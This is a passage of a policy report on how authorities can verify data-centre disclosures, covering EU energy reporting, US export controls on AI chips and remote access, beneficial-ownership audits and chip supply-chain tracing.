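The EU regulation requires operators to keep records of their measuring points and devices for at least ten years, so an auditor could reconstruct how they arrived at a figure. But it doesn't establish any inspections or require an independent audit. In the first reporting round, operators could leave out some measurements for technical reasons, and in the first two rounds, colocation operators could report server capacity for only part of their floor area. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, a review of the EU reports,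 checks data quality by counting the valid data points for each indicator. This kind of check can catch missing or implausible numbers, but it can't detect false numbers that are plausible.

Ofcom would have much stronger powers. It could demand information, inspect sites, interview staff, enter premises and fine operators that failed to comply. But its job would be to check compliance with security duties, and an inspector looking for weak access controls would have no particular reason to count GPUs. Ofcom may also be short of staff. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee urged ministers to give regulators enough resources to enforce the cyber rules.

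AI Now wants a federal agency to monitor disclosures, but doesn't explain how the agency would discover a shell company the developer hadn't disclosed. Electricity use is probably the easiest item in any of these schemes to verify, because the utility meters it. An authority would need other evidence to check the owner's name or the number of chips.

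## What do US export controls require data centres to reveal?

Energy and planning authorities mostly rely on operators to file honest reports. BIS, the US export-control agency, has more leverage over data centres abroad, because it can withhold their chips. In 2024 it offered operators easier access to chips if they disclosed a great deal about themselves. Since November 2026 it has also required licences based on who a data centre's customers are and how much computing they get.

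### The 2024 programme for pre-approved data centres

In October 2024, BIS created the Data Center Validated End User programme, under which approved data centres could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each export. Sites in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could not apply. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), applicants had to submit:

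- a list of current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it
- an overview of any business or corporate relationships with organisations on US export and sanctions blacklists
- a plan for keeping prohibited technology and vendors out of the supply chain
- the physical and digital security arrangements, including which staff could reach the machines
- a plan describing how much computing each end use would require.

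These questions supplemented those in an older programme for companies in China and India, which already required an overview of the applicant's structure and ownership. The applicant's national government also had to give the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the chips.

An approved operator had to let US officials review its records and visit the site. BIS could also make approval conditional on the operator not supplying computing above certain thresholds to countries of concern. This small programme could therefore limit remote access two years before the November 2026 rule.

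Every six months, the operator had to report its chip inventory, when the chips arrived and who received them, how it was using its computing, and who its customers were. A chip that arrived in January would appear in a report due on 15 July that year. The equivalent wait under the EU's energy reports is 16 months.

Companies that reexported chips to an approved site had to file half-yearly reports too, giving the quantity, value and export-control category. BIS could therefore compare the seller's count with the operator's, a check that none of the energy or planning schemes allows. The reports would have been less useful for checking computing capacity, because an H100 and a Rubin GPU fall into the same category despite a ninefold difference in TPP, though the price would have been a strong clue to which chip was shipped.

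Bureau of Industry and Security officials expected only ten applications, so the programme was likely to cover only a small share of the world's data centres. The Biden administration rewrote it three and a half months after it began.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, set the country quotas of 790 million TPP mentioned earlier. It also split the data-centre programme into "universal" approvals, which a company could use in many countries, and "national" ones.

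Holders of universal approvals would have had to disclose much more about their computing as a whole. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile required companies to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building a data centre in a new one. Companies from a short list of trusted countries could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside those countries. BIS could not have checked that cap by looking at one site.

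Smaller buyers could have used a licence exception instead. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more under that exception required advance notice to BIS. A shipment of 203 H100s, about 2% of the hypothetical 10,000-chip site, would have reached that threshold.

Most of these duties never took effect in practice. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law summary, gives 15 May 2025 as the compliance date for most of the rule, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reported that BIS planned to rescind it formally by 30 September, the end of the 2026 fiscal year. BIS rescinded it in November.

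The November rule removed most of what the Diffusion Rule had added. The 2024 programme came before the Diffusion Rule, and BIS could easily reuse its central idea of allowing chip exports in return for disclosure and inspection.

### Buying chips and renting them

For 18 months, the written regulations differed from what BIS enforced, which caused confusion about one of the most important ownership tests. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, even if the company itself was elsewhere. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. These companies are called "covered companies" below.

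The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its own worldwide licensing system. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing that system, exporters asked whether they could now sell without a licence to, for example, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, stated that they still needed a licence because the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never suspended it.

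The guidance came a year late, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips exporters had sent to such companies in the meantime. The guidance clarified what an exporter had to find out about a buyer, but it did not require anyone to report the chips already delivered. It also told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

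A covered company that could not buy chips could still rent them, because BIS had issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a licence.

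This left operators with little legal reason to investigate their customers' parent companies, although some had a commercial reason to do so, because they wanted more Nvidia chips the following year and needed to avoid trouble with BIS. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), written nine months before the November rule, described data centres as already expected to carry out risk-based due diligence in exchange for controlled technology.

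### The licence for remote access

The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows the 2009 opinion without overturning it. BIS licenses the export or transfer of the chips and makes the licence depend on what the data centre will do with them, but it still does not license the sale of computing time as such.

An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide covered companies with more than 12 million TPP. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. The restriction covers indirect as well as direct access, so a Chinese developer that rents through a Singaporean reseller should count the same as one that rents from the operator. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider licence applications case by case.

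Smaller arrangements are exempt from this requirement. The operator of the 10,000-chip site could rent 757 of its H100s, about 7.6% of its capacity, to covered companies without a licence.

The threshold is set in TPP, which measures speed, so it doesn't account for how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rented 757 H100s for a year would get 6.6 million GPU-hours and stay below the threshold, while one that rented 2,000 for a day would exceed it with only 48,000 GPU-hours. A regulator concerned with how much training a customer can do would also need to know the duration of the rental.

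It also matters whether customers are counted separately or together. Ten Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would together have 15.8 million TPP, though none would have more than 1.6 million. The cautious approach is to add them up, because the threshold is for "aggregate" TPP and Morrison Foerster describe it as applying to computing for covered "companies", in the plural.

BIS says the rule targets overseas data centres. A Chinese company renting H100s in Texas seems to fall outside it, because nobody has exported the chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers that would have helped fill this gap, but it was never enacted.

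### Linked data centres

Because the rule counts linked data centres together, an operator cannot always stay below the threshold by splitting customers between buildings. An operator that rents covered companies 400 H100s in each of two halls supplies 6.3 million TPP from each hall. It needs no licence if the halls operate separately, but it does if they share work and data as a unified whole, because their combined 12.7 million TPP then counts.

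Satellite images would not show whether two halls are linked, because that depends on how the operator has configured its network and software. The operator would have to disclose the connections between its sites, and an inspector would have to examine them from the inside.

Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves covered companies from the rest. This could make compliance easier to demonstrate, since the separate part would have its own machines, customers and total. Separation could also help an operator stay below the threshold without serving fewer Chinese customers.

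The aggregation covers only computing power within a linked network. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and get 111 million TPP, nine times the threshold, without any one data centre reaching it. The company would struggle to train one large model across them but could run finished models without difficulty. BIS would notice the pattern only if it could compare customer lists from different operators.

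### Headquarters, ultimate parents and owners

The licence requirement depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but complying with it requires broader due diligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says data centres and chip exporters must look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the countries concerned.

Suppose a Singaporean AI company is 40% owned by Chinese investors and 60% by its founders in Singapore. It has no parent company and its headquarters is not in a covered country, so it does not obviously meet the test for a licence. The operator is still supposed to discover the Chinese investors' stake. A sensible operator would then find out whether those investors control the company in practice and record the answer, though two careful operators could easily reach different conclusions about the same customer.

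A company with a beneficial owner in Shanghai raises a similar difficulty if every company in its ownership chain, including the ultimate parent, has a Singapore address. A list of headquarters addresses would not reveal that owner. How far an operator can trace such a chain is a separate problem.

The two US ownership tests probably don't cover a landlord that supplies only the building and power. The requirement that BIS reaffirmed in May 2026 covers the company receiving the chips, and the November rule covers the customers using them.

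### Recommender systems

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social-media users. The government says it exempted them because they do not pose the same threat to national security. Large Chinese retailers and social-media companies can therefore keep renting foreign computing for these systems.

The exemption makes disclosure harder because it depends on what the customer runs. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s for its recommendation system and trains a language model on them at night. Its bill and declared number of chips would be the same as if it ran only the recommendation system. An operator relying on the exemption would need some evidence of the workload, which customers have good reasons to keep private. The operator would be safer if it limited the use of the machines by contract and required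 the customer to report changes, but it could not detect a false statement through a contract alone.

### When an existing site takes a new customer

Ordinary export checks take place before a sale, but the November rule continues to apply afterwards. If a data centre starts supplying covered companies above the threshold, its owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence, even if the chips have been in the same hall for years. Morrison Foerster note that this applies whether or not the current holder took part in the original export.

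An operator now has to monitor its customers' growth and ownership for as long as it has the chips, which fills a gap in Avellar's recommendation to search ownership only before shipment. If a Chinese group bought a Dutch customer with 1,000 H100s, the customer would become a covered company and the operator would need a licence, even though no machine had moved and the customer's name was the same.

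The operator also has to know what is inside its servers. Under the usual *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product with only a small share of US content can be exempt from US export controls. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule removes this exemption where someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. A server assembled in Taiwan with controlled US-origin chips is then subject to the restriction even if the chips make up little of its value.

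Data centres that were already supplying covered companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The licence must be granted by the deadline, so an operator that applies in time could still miss it if BIS is slow. Losing access to future chips would be a serious penalty for most operators, but much less serious for one that already has all the chips it wants.

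### Shipments to five countries

The rule deals separately with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of these countries, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list.

BIS could learn a good deal about computing capacity from these licences. As of August 2026, the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile required applicants to state the aggregate TPP of each item they wanted to export. If BIS keeps that requirement, it will have a running total of the capacity it has approved for Malaysia, for example. Malaysia's government could compare this total with its own planned count of imported GPUs, and neither government would have to rely on the operators.

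The licence requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In return, BIS gets regular reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the company exporting or transferring the chips must file these reports, so the data centre may not have to file anything itself.

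This exemption covers only the five-country licence. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia that supplied a Chinese company with 20 million TPP would still need the licence for remote access. Knowing that the parent company is American also reveals little about who else is at the site. The American company could place its chips in a hall owned by somebody else, and the exemption would apply no matter who owned that landlord.

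### What reaches BIS and what anyone checks

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China and Russia must now identify their end users. A data centre could do this without reporting those users to the government.

| Situation | What someone must find out | What BIS receives | Who checks it |
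|---|---|---|---|
| Approved site under the 2024 programme | Customers, blacklisted partners and vendors | Application, then half-yearly inventories and customer lists | US agencies, with on-site reviews |
| Site above 12 million TPP for covered companies | Customers' headquarters, parents and owners; computing supplied | Licence application | BIS, when it reviews the application |
| Site that considers itself below the threshold | The same | No licence application | Nobody, unless BIS investigates |
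| US-headquartered recipient in the five countries | Recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent | Regular reports on the chips | BIS, from the reports |

The third row is the most worrying. An operator that overlooks a customer's Chinese parent, or wrongly treats two sites as unlinked, may conclude that it supplies only 8 million TPP and does not need a licence. BIS would then receive neither the customer list nor the calculation that would reveal the mistake.

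One remedy would be a short annual declaration from every foreign data centre that receives more than a certain amount of controlled computing, including those that claim to have no covered customers. BIS could compare a sample of the declarations with exporters' records and the customers' corporate filings. This would create more paperwork for honest operators, but far less than the 2024 programme did, and BIS could punish a false declaration more easily than an honest misreading of the threshold.

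BIS can investigate without such a declaration. It can ask a chip seller for its records. In the case of the Singaporean company Megaspeed, Commerce Department agents also carried out on-site checks with local police. But these steps are responses to suspicion, and they need a foreign government's cooperation.

### The case for the rule and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the new control as a logical extension of the existing limits on buying chips, and warns that rented computing could support weapons development and cyber-espionage. The argument is partly persuasive, because someone training a model gets much the same benefit from a chip in Johor as from one in Shenzhen. However, the operator in Johor can cut off access.

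Industry's strongest complaint is probably about past conduct. Morrison Foerster write that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that served covered companies remotely. Operators had two published opinions, from 2009 and 2014, supporting their view that cloud access was lawful. If BIS now treats some of those arrangements as violations, operators will be reluctant to disclose them in a licence application. BIS would get much better information before the February deadline if it clearly promised not to penalise past remote access that operators report voluntarily.

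Aggregating linked sites is also difficult. Cloud companies routinely connect their sites and copy data between them for reliability, so much of a large provider's network could count as linked. Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for public comments. BIS has good reason to keep some form of aggregation, since operators could otherwise stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer's computing between small halls. It would help to define a link by measurable features, such as connection speed or whether one job can run across both sites.

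Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, only 29 days before existing data centres need their licences, which makes corrections difficult.

There are also doubts about who will enforce the rule. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The authorship does not by itself weaken the rule, but BIS will have to decide what counts as a link or a recommender system under definitions it did not write, while reviewing licences for five more countries and every large foreign site with covered customers.

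Politics may affect enforcement more than staffing does. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter licensing, and companies risk being added to the Entity List, BIS's main export blacklist. Miller & Chevalier count 143 additions to that list in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. ABC News reports that President Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary may have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid damaging relations with China. Operators will presumably consider such delays when deciding how carefully to investigate their customers.

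The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would give BIS firmer legal authority over remote access to chips by extending export controls to it directly. BIS currently has to regulate remote access through its controls on how the chips are used. Senators have also proposed requiring the Commerce Department to track AI chips after export. Tracking would give BIS evidence of where the chips are, but BIS would still depend on operators to find out who is using them.

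## How can an auditor establish who owns and controls a data centre?

US export rules depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and AI Now would require developers to name every company in a project. In both cases, someone has to check the information companies provide. An auditor first has to work out which companies to ask about, because different companies may own the land, building, power supply, chips and debt.

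### The layers at Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a useful example because several of the companies involved have described their roles. Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing* reports that the developers hold the 900-acre site on a ground lease with Lancium, another data-centre developer, which also provides power infrastructure. A ground lease lets a tenant put its own buildings on someone else's land. The buildings belong to a joint venture between Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and a small investment firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure.

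Most of the money came from lenders. Two loans, largely from JPMorgan, supplied $9.6 billion, and Crusoe and Blue Owl put in about $5 billion in cash, according to press reports quoted by the blogger M.G. Siegler. Oracle has a long-term lease on the site and sub-leases it to OpenAI. Stargate, the company set up for the wider project, had not invested in the site.

| Layer | Company at Abilene |
|---|---|
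| Land and power infrastructure | Lancium |
| Buildings | Joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl funds and Primary |
| Construction loans | Mostly JPMorgan |
| Long-term lease | Oracle |
| Chips | Oracle, according to Epoch AI |
| Use of the computing | OpenAI, under a sub-lease |

An auditor could not have filled in this table from any one company's announcement. Crusoe (2025) named its partners in the joint venture but did not say who would own the chips. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), a press release from Blue Owl's lawyers, describes the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant". The table leaves out the investors in Blue Owl's funds, who are another layer of owners.

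### Control without shares

The owner of a large data centre is often a project company, which investors set up to hold a single site or batch of chips. The project company signs the lease and borrows the money. If it fails, the lenders can usually claim its assets but not those of the investors behind it. There are good commercial reasons for this, but it means the company named on the title deed may have no staff, website or history.

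In a chip-backed loan, the project company pledges its chips as security, often along with the payments it expects from its customer. Lambda's $1 billion of private debt, for chips that Microsoft will lease, may well work this way. If the chip owner at the hypothetical 10,000-chip site borrowed on similar terms, the lender would hold no shares, so an auditor would not find it in the share register. But the loan agreement might require the lender's consent before the owner could move the chips, replace the operator or drop the main customer. After a default, the lender could sell the chips or take over the company.

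A sole customer can have similar influence. One tenant took all of Abilene's first phase on a long lease. Such a customer can often dictate the hardware, the security rules and who may enter the building, because the operator would struggle to repay its loans without the rent. The customer's influence is probably greatest before it signs, when it can still leave. According to Siegler, xAI withdrew from Abilene and Microsoft then decided not to take the lease.

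Suppliers can also have some control over a data centre. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to find out who ultimately owns or controls each vendor of power, cooling and control systems, and who updates the software. A vendor with remote access to the cooling system might be able to shut down a site without owning any part of it.

### Who counts as an owner

The legal owner of a company is whoever appears on its share register, while the beneficial owner may be hidden behind nominees and holding companies. Control is the ability to decide what the company does, whether through votes, a contract or informal influence. Suppose a lawyer holds all of a company's shares for a client, and the client has promised a creditor not to sell any of the company's assets without permission. The lawyer is the legal owner and the client is the beneficial owner, but the creditor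 has some control.

Most ownership tests use a percentage threshold. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) counts people as beneficial owners if they have a stake of 25% or more in a company, whether in shares, votes or another form of ownership, or if they control it or benefit from it in some other way. If five investors each held 20%, none would reach the threshold, and an authority would have to show that they acted together before treating them as controlling the company.

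Some authorities deal with this by adding stakes together. OFAC, the sanctions office of the US Treasury, blocks any company in which sanctioned people have a combined stake of 50% or more. If three of the five investors were under sanctions, OFAC would block the company because their stakes add up to 60%.

Morrison Foerster note that Hong Kong counts as part of China under the headquarters test in the November 2026 chip rule, so moving a head office from Shenzhen to Hong Kong would not change the result. Moving it to Singapore might, if no parent company remained in China.

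### A 60% stake in a 60% stake

Suppose a firm owns 60% of company A, and company A owns 60% of the operator of the 10,000-chip site. To find the firm's economic share of the operator, an auditor multiplies the two stakes:

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36%

If the operator paid a dividend and company A passed on its whole share, the firm would receive 36% of the money.

The firm's control does not shrink in the same way. With 60% of the votes in company A, it can normally choose the directors, who decide how company A votes its 60% stake in the operator. A test that follows majority control through each link therefore attributes the whole operator to the firm.

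The difference grows with every extra company in the chain. With three links of 60%, the firm's economic share is 21.6%, which is below the EU's 25% threshold. With five links it is less than 8%, although the firm still has a majority at every step. If an authority only multiplies the percentages, an owner can get below almost any threshold by adding companies.

Following majorities has the opposite weakness, because it ignores any stake below half. If the firm owned 49% of company A and company A owned all of the operator, the firm's economic share would rise from 36% to 49%, but the test would attribute none of the operator to the firm. *OFAC Calculation Indirect Ownership 50 Rule* calls the Treasury's method of calculating indirect ownership "extremely idiosyncratic". In its example, someone owns 10% of a company that owns 80% of another. Multiplying the stakes gives that person 8% of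 the second company, while the Treasury's method gives them none.

### The suspended US rule on affiliates

In September 2025, BIS adopted the Treasury's test for its own blacklist, the Entity List. Until then, the restrictions did not apply to a foreign subsidiary of a blacklisted company if it was legally distinct from its parent and BIS had not listed it separately. BIS was concerned that blacklisted companies could create new subsidiaries abroad to buy what they wanted.

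The affiliates rule, as published in the Federal Register (2025), automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies had a combined stake of at least 50%, directly or indirectly. In one of its examples, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of company C, so C faces the restrictions. Company C owns 50% of company D, so D faces them too, even though the two listed companies' economic share of D is only 25%.

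If an exporter knew that a listed company had a stake in the buyer but could not establish how large the stake was, the rule would also have required the exporter to resolve the question, obtain a licence or find an exception before shipping. BIS treated significant minority stakes and shared directors as warning signs that called for further checks.

The rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce, so the rule's future may depend more on trade talks than on its merits.

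The choice of test decides whether the operator in the 60% example counts as belonging to the firm:

| Test | Does the operator count as the firm's? |
|---|---|
| Multiplied stake of at least 50% | No, because the stake is 36% |
| Multiplied stake of at least 25% | Yes |
| At least 50% at every link (Treasury sanctions and the suspended affiliates rule) | Yes |
| Entity List during the suspension | No, unless BIS has listed the operator too |
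| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Yes, if the firm is at the top of the chain |
| Control in practice | Probably, unless other shareholders have a veto |

An operator can therefore answer "no" truthfully under one rule and "yes" under another. The auditor should record the stakes and voting rights at every link in the ownership chain before applying the test the law requires. A declaration that names only "the owner" would let the operator choose the test.

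### The audit, from registers to money

**Company registers.** The auditor can start with the operator's organisation chart but should check it against company registers. The auditor lists the exact legal names and registration numbers of the landlord, chip owner and operator, and looks up each in the country where it is registered. The auditor then does the same for every corporate shareholder until the chain reaches people, a government or a company with widely held shares.

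Shareholder agreements are private contracts that can give a small shareholder the right to appoint directors, veto the budget or buy more shares later. Google's warrants to buy about 14% of TeraWulf, the landlord at Lake Mariner, for example, would not appear on a list of current shareholders. WilmerHale warn that even a minority stake can trigger a national-security review of foreign investment in the United States. Since an operator could hide a side agreement, the auditor should ask each major shareholder to certify the same set of documents separately.

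The auditor needs the financing documents to find out what the borrower has pledged, which decisions require the lender's consent and who takes over after a default. The lender is the best source for the loan agreement because it has its own reasons to keep a complete copy. It may also have a file on the borrower's owners, though this could be several years old. US banks still have to identify the beneficial owners of their corporate customers, but Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that since February they have only had to do so when a customer opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the old information, and when their own risk procedures call for it.

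Title deeds, ground leases, planning applications and grid connection agreements name the companies that own the land, applied for permission and pay for the electricity. The operator does not keep these records, so an auditor can use them to check its declaration. If a company missing from the declaration has been paying the power bill, the operator needs to explain why.

**Directors.** The auditor compares the boards and addresses of companies in the ownership chain with those of supposedly unrelated companies. A shared director is weak evidence on its own, because professional directors may sit on many unrelated boards. The evidence is stronger if the same person also signed the loan or negotiated the chip purchase.

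**Source of funds.** The auditor traces the money that paid for the shares, the building and the chips. A recent sanctions case shows why this matters. IPI Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago, ran a fund that bought, built and operated data centres. According to OFAC (2025), a British Virgin Islands company called Definition Services committed $50 million to the fund in 2017 and 2018. A family trust in Delaware ultimately owned Definition, and the trust's money had come from Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch whom the United States sanctioned in April 2018.

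IPI did most of the usual checks. It consulted a sanctions lawyer, screened the names in the documents without finding a match, and obtained written confirmation that Kerimov was not affiliated with Definition or its owners. The lawyer advised that IPI did not have to block the account, because Kerimov did not formally own 50% of Definition. But the trust's papers named Kerimov as the original source of its money. IPI had also not told the lawyer that one of its senior members had met Kerimov at his estate in Nice to discuss investments. IPI made or received another 51 payments involving Definition over four years, and later paid about $11.5 million to settle the case.

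Kerimov was a passive investor on paper, and OFAC does not suggest that he could direct a data centre or access its machines, so his stake might have mattered little to an export-control agency. But none of IPI's formal checks found a problem, even though its own staff knew the money was his. An auditor should therefore interview the people who raised the money as well as read the documents. Blue Owl, one of the partners at Abilene, has since bought IPI, so anyone auditing Blue Owl's data centres may also have to look at IPI's earlier investors.

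OFAC issued guidance on sham transactions in March 2026, partly in response to cases like this. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes the 50% threshold as "a floor, not a ceiling" for corporate checks. The guidance's warning signs include transfers to relatives or close associates, transfers shortly before or after someone comes under sanctions, prices that an unrelated buyer would not accept, and evasive answers. Most of these would be useful in a data centre audit. For example, if an investor with Chinese owners sold its stake to a former employee a week before the application for chips, the auditor should ask how the employee paid for it.

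An ownership audit goes out of date as soon as someone sells shares or misses a loan payment. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published guidelines on monitoring existing customers on 2 December 2026. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, reads them as repeatedly stressing that banks and other regulated firms need to notice new owners. The guidelines do not apply to data-centre audits, but a regulator could similarly require operators to report new shareholders, directors and lenders within a month, and repeat the full audit after any change that might affect control.

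### Ownership registers in 2026

The owners of American companies are harder to trace than an auditor might expect. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was supposed to make tens of millions of companies report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency. Reporting began in January 2024, but the Treasury stopped enforcing the requirement against American companies in March 2025. On 11 August 2026, FinCEN announced that it was making their exemption permanent and would delete the information US persons had already submitted.

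The US duty to report beneficial owners now covers only companies formed abroad that have registered to do business in a US state, and they have to report only their non-American owners. A Singaporean company that registers in Texas to run a data centre may have to report its foreign owners, but it can easily avoid this by running the data centre through a Delaware subsidiary, which is an American company and does not have to report anyone.

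A court may strike down the exemption. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October, arguing that FinCEN had in effect rewritten the law. They are also challenging FinCEN's plan to delete existing records. If they win after the deletion, companies may have to file again, and there would be no old entries to compare with the new ones.

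A 2015 directive required EU countries to keep beneficial-ownership registers, and a later directive opened them to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access on privacy grounds. Public authorities kept their access, and the Sixth Anti-Money Laundering Directive now sets out who else may see the registers. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 the European Commission sent formal letters to 18 member states, including Germany, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. These states had missed deadlines for the access rules or had not told the Commission about their changes. By late November some had passed a law but still had no working access route, while others had only a bill or a draft.

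This matters less to a police force than to a journalist or a private auditor. An export-control agency or AI regulator could fall somewhere in between, because government access was designed for fighting financial crime. A law on data-centre disclosure should state that the regulator may search the register.

Minority shareholders are harder to find. The Court of Justice ruled on 3 September 2026 that EU company law does not require disclosure of information about all shareholders, including minority ones (Stinga and Zachariou, 2026, *European court decides on public access to shareholder information*). Someone with 20% of an operator and a veto over its budget might therefore appear in neither the public company file nor the beneficial-ownership register. The auditor would have to find them through the shareholder agreement.

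The United Kingdom has concentrated on confirming that the people on its register are real. According to Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), identity checks would be voluntary from April 2025 and compulsory for new directors from that autumn, with a transition period for existing directors and other affected people ending in autumn 2026. The checks also cover "persons with significant control", the UK's term for beneficial owners. They should make it harder to register a company under an invented name, but a nominee who holds shares for someone else can still pass with a genuine passport.

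Offshore companies and trusts remain the largest gap in tracing ownership. An auditor tracing Definition Services would have had to rely on whatever the British Virgin Islands collected and was willing to share, and would then have reached a trust, which has no shareholders to look up. A regulator could leave this work to the operator by refusing to accept a declaration until the operator has documented the whole ownership chain, much as the affiliates rule would have stopped exporters from shipping while a listed company's stake was unclear. This would inconvenience pension funds and other legitimate investors that use offshore funds for tax reasons, so it makes sense to require full documentation only above a certain stake, or where the investor has a veto.

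### How accurate the registers are

The evidence that ownership registers are useful is stronger than the evidence that they are accurate. Transparency International EU describes how its Czech branch used Slovakia's public register in 2018 to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. The entry was in a foreign register, which is a reason to search abroad even when the data centre and its operator are domestic. But an auditor can learn little from one successful search about how many other entries are wrong.

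Luxembourg's experience is harder to interpret. In 2020, the year after it set up its register, the country lost more companies than it gained for the first time in its history. Some owners may have closed their companies to avoid being named, which would suggest that they expected the register to work. Others may just have closed companies they no longer used. An auditor also cannot tell from the closures whether the remaining companies told the truth.

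EU countries partly rely on banks and other regulated firms to find mistakes in ownership registers, by filing a discrepancy report when an entry differs from what they know about a customer. Boffa (2026), in *Firms may see leniency on discrepancy reports*, reports that registers may be lenient about older entries, because the EU's new format rules will not apply to them immediately. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation applies directly from 10 July 2027, according to Nonnemann, in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*, so for a while an auditor may find old and new entries with different levels of detail. A bank would also have no discrepancy to report if the owner gave the same false name to both the bank and the register.

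A regulator could measure the register's accuracy by carrying out the full audit on a sample of data-centre operators and chip owners, then counting how often the register had the right beneficial owner. If the register was right about 95% of American-owned companies but only half of those with an offshore parent, for example, the regulator could spend more of its time on companies with offshore parents.

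## How can the origin and location of the chips be traced?

An auditor who knows who owns the 10,000-chip site may still not know whether its chips arrived lawfully. To find out, the auditor has to trace the chips from the factory to the rack, then check that they are still there. Makers and sellers keep good records of the early steps because they need them for invoices and warranties, but the records get much worse after the first sale.

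### From the design to the rack

An H100 at the site began as a design by Nvidia, which has no chip factories. Nvidia sent the design to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC etched many copies of the H100 onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Each copy was then packaged, which means it was joined to its memory. TSMC packages many of Nvidia's chips itself, but specialist companies also do this work. A server maker then installed the H100 in a server with three others, and a distributor sold the server to the chip owner.

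| Step | Record | Who holds it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design files and rated speed | Nvidia | How many chips the foundry made |
| Fabrication | Wafer and batch numbers | Foundry | What the packager builds from the silicon |
| Packaging and testing | Chip identifier and test results | Packager and Nvidia | The eventual buyer |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers of the server and its boards | Server maker | The eventual site, if a distributor is buying |
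| Distribution | Invoices, shipping papers and customs entries | Sellers, carriers and customs | Any later sale |
| Installation | Asset list and rack positions | Operator | Anything the operator chooses not to list |

Chips can't be counted reliably until they have been tested. A wafer has room for about 60 chips as large as the H100, but some are faulty, and outsiders don't know how many. If the companies understated the share of good chips by ten percentage points, 6,000 chips from every 1,000 wafers would be missing from the records. An authority would do better to register each chip when it passes its final test, because by then it has an identifier and a known speed.

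### Where the trail breaks

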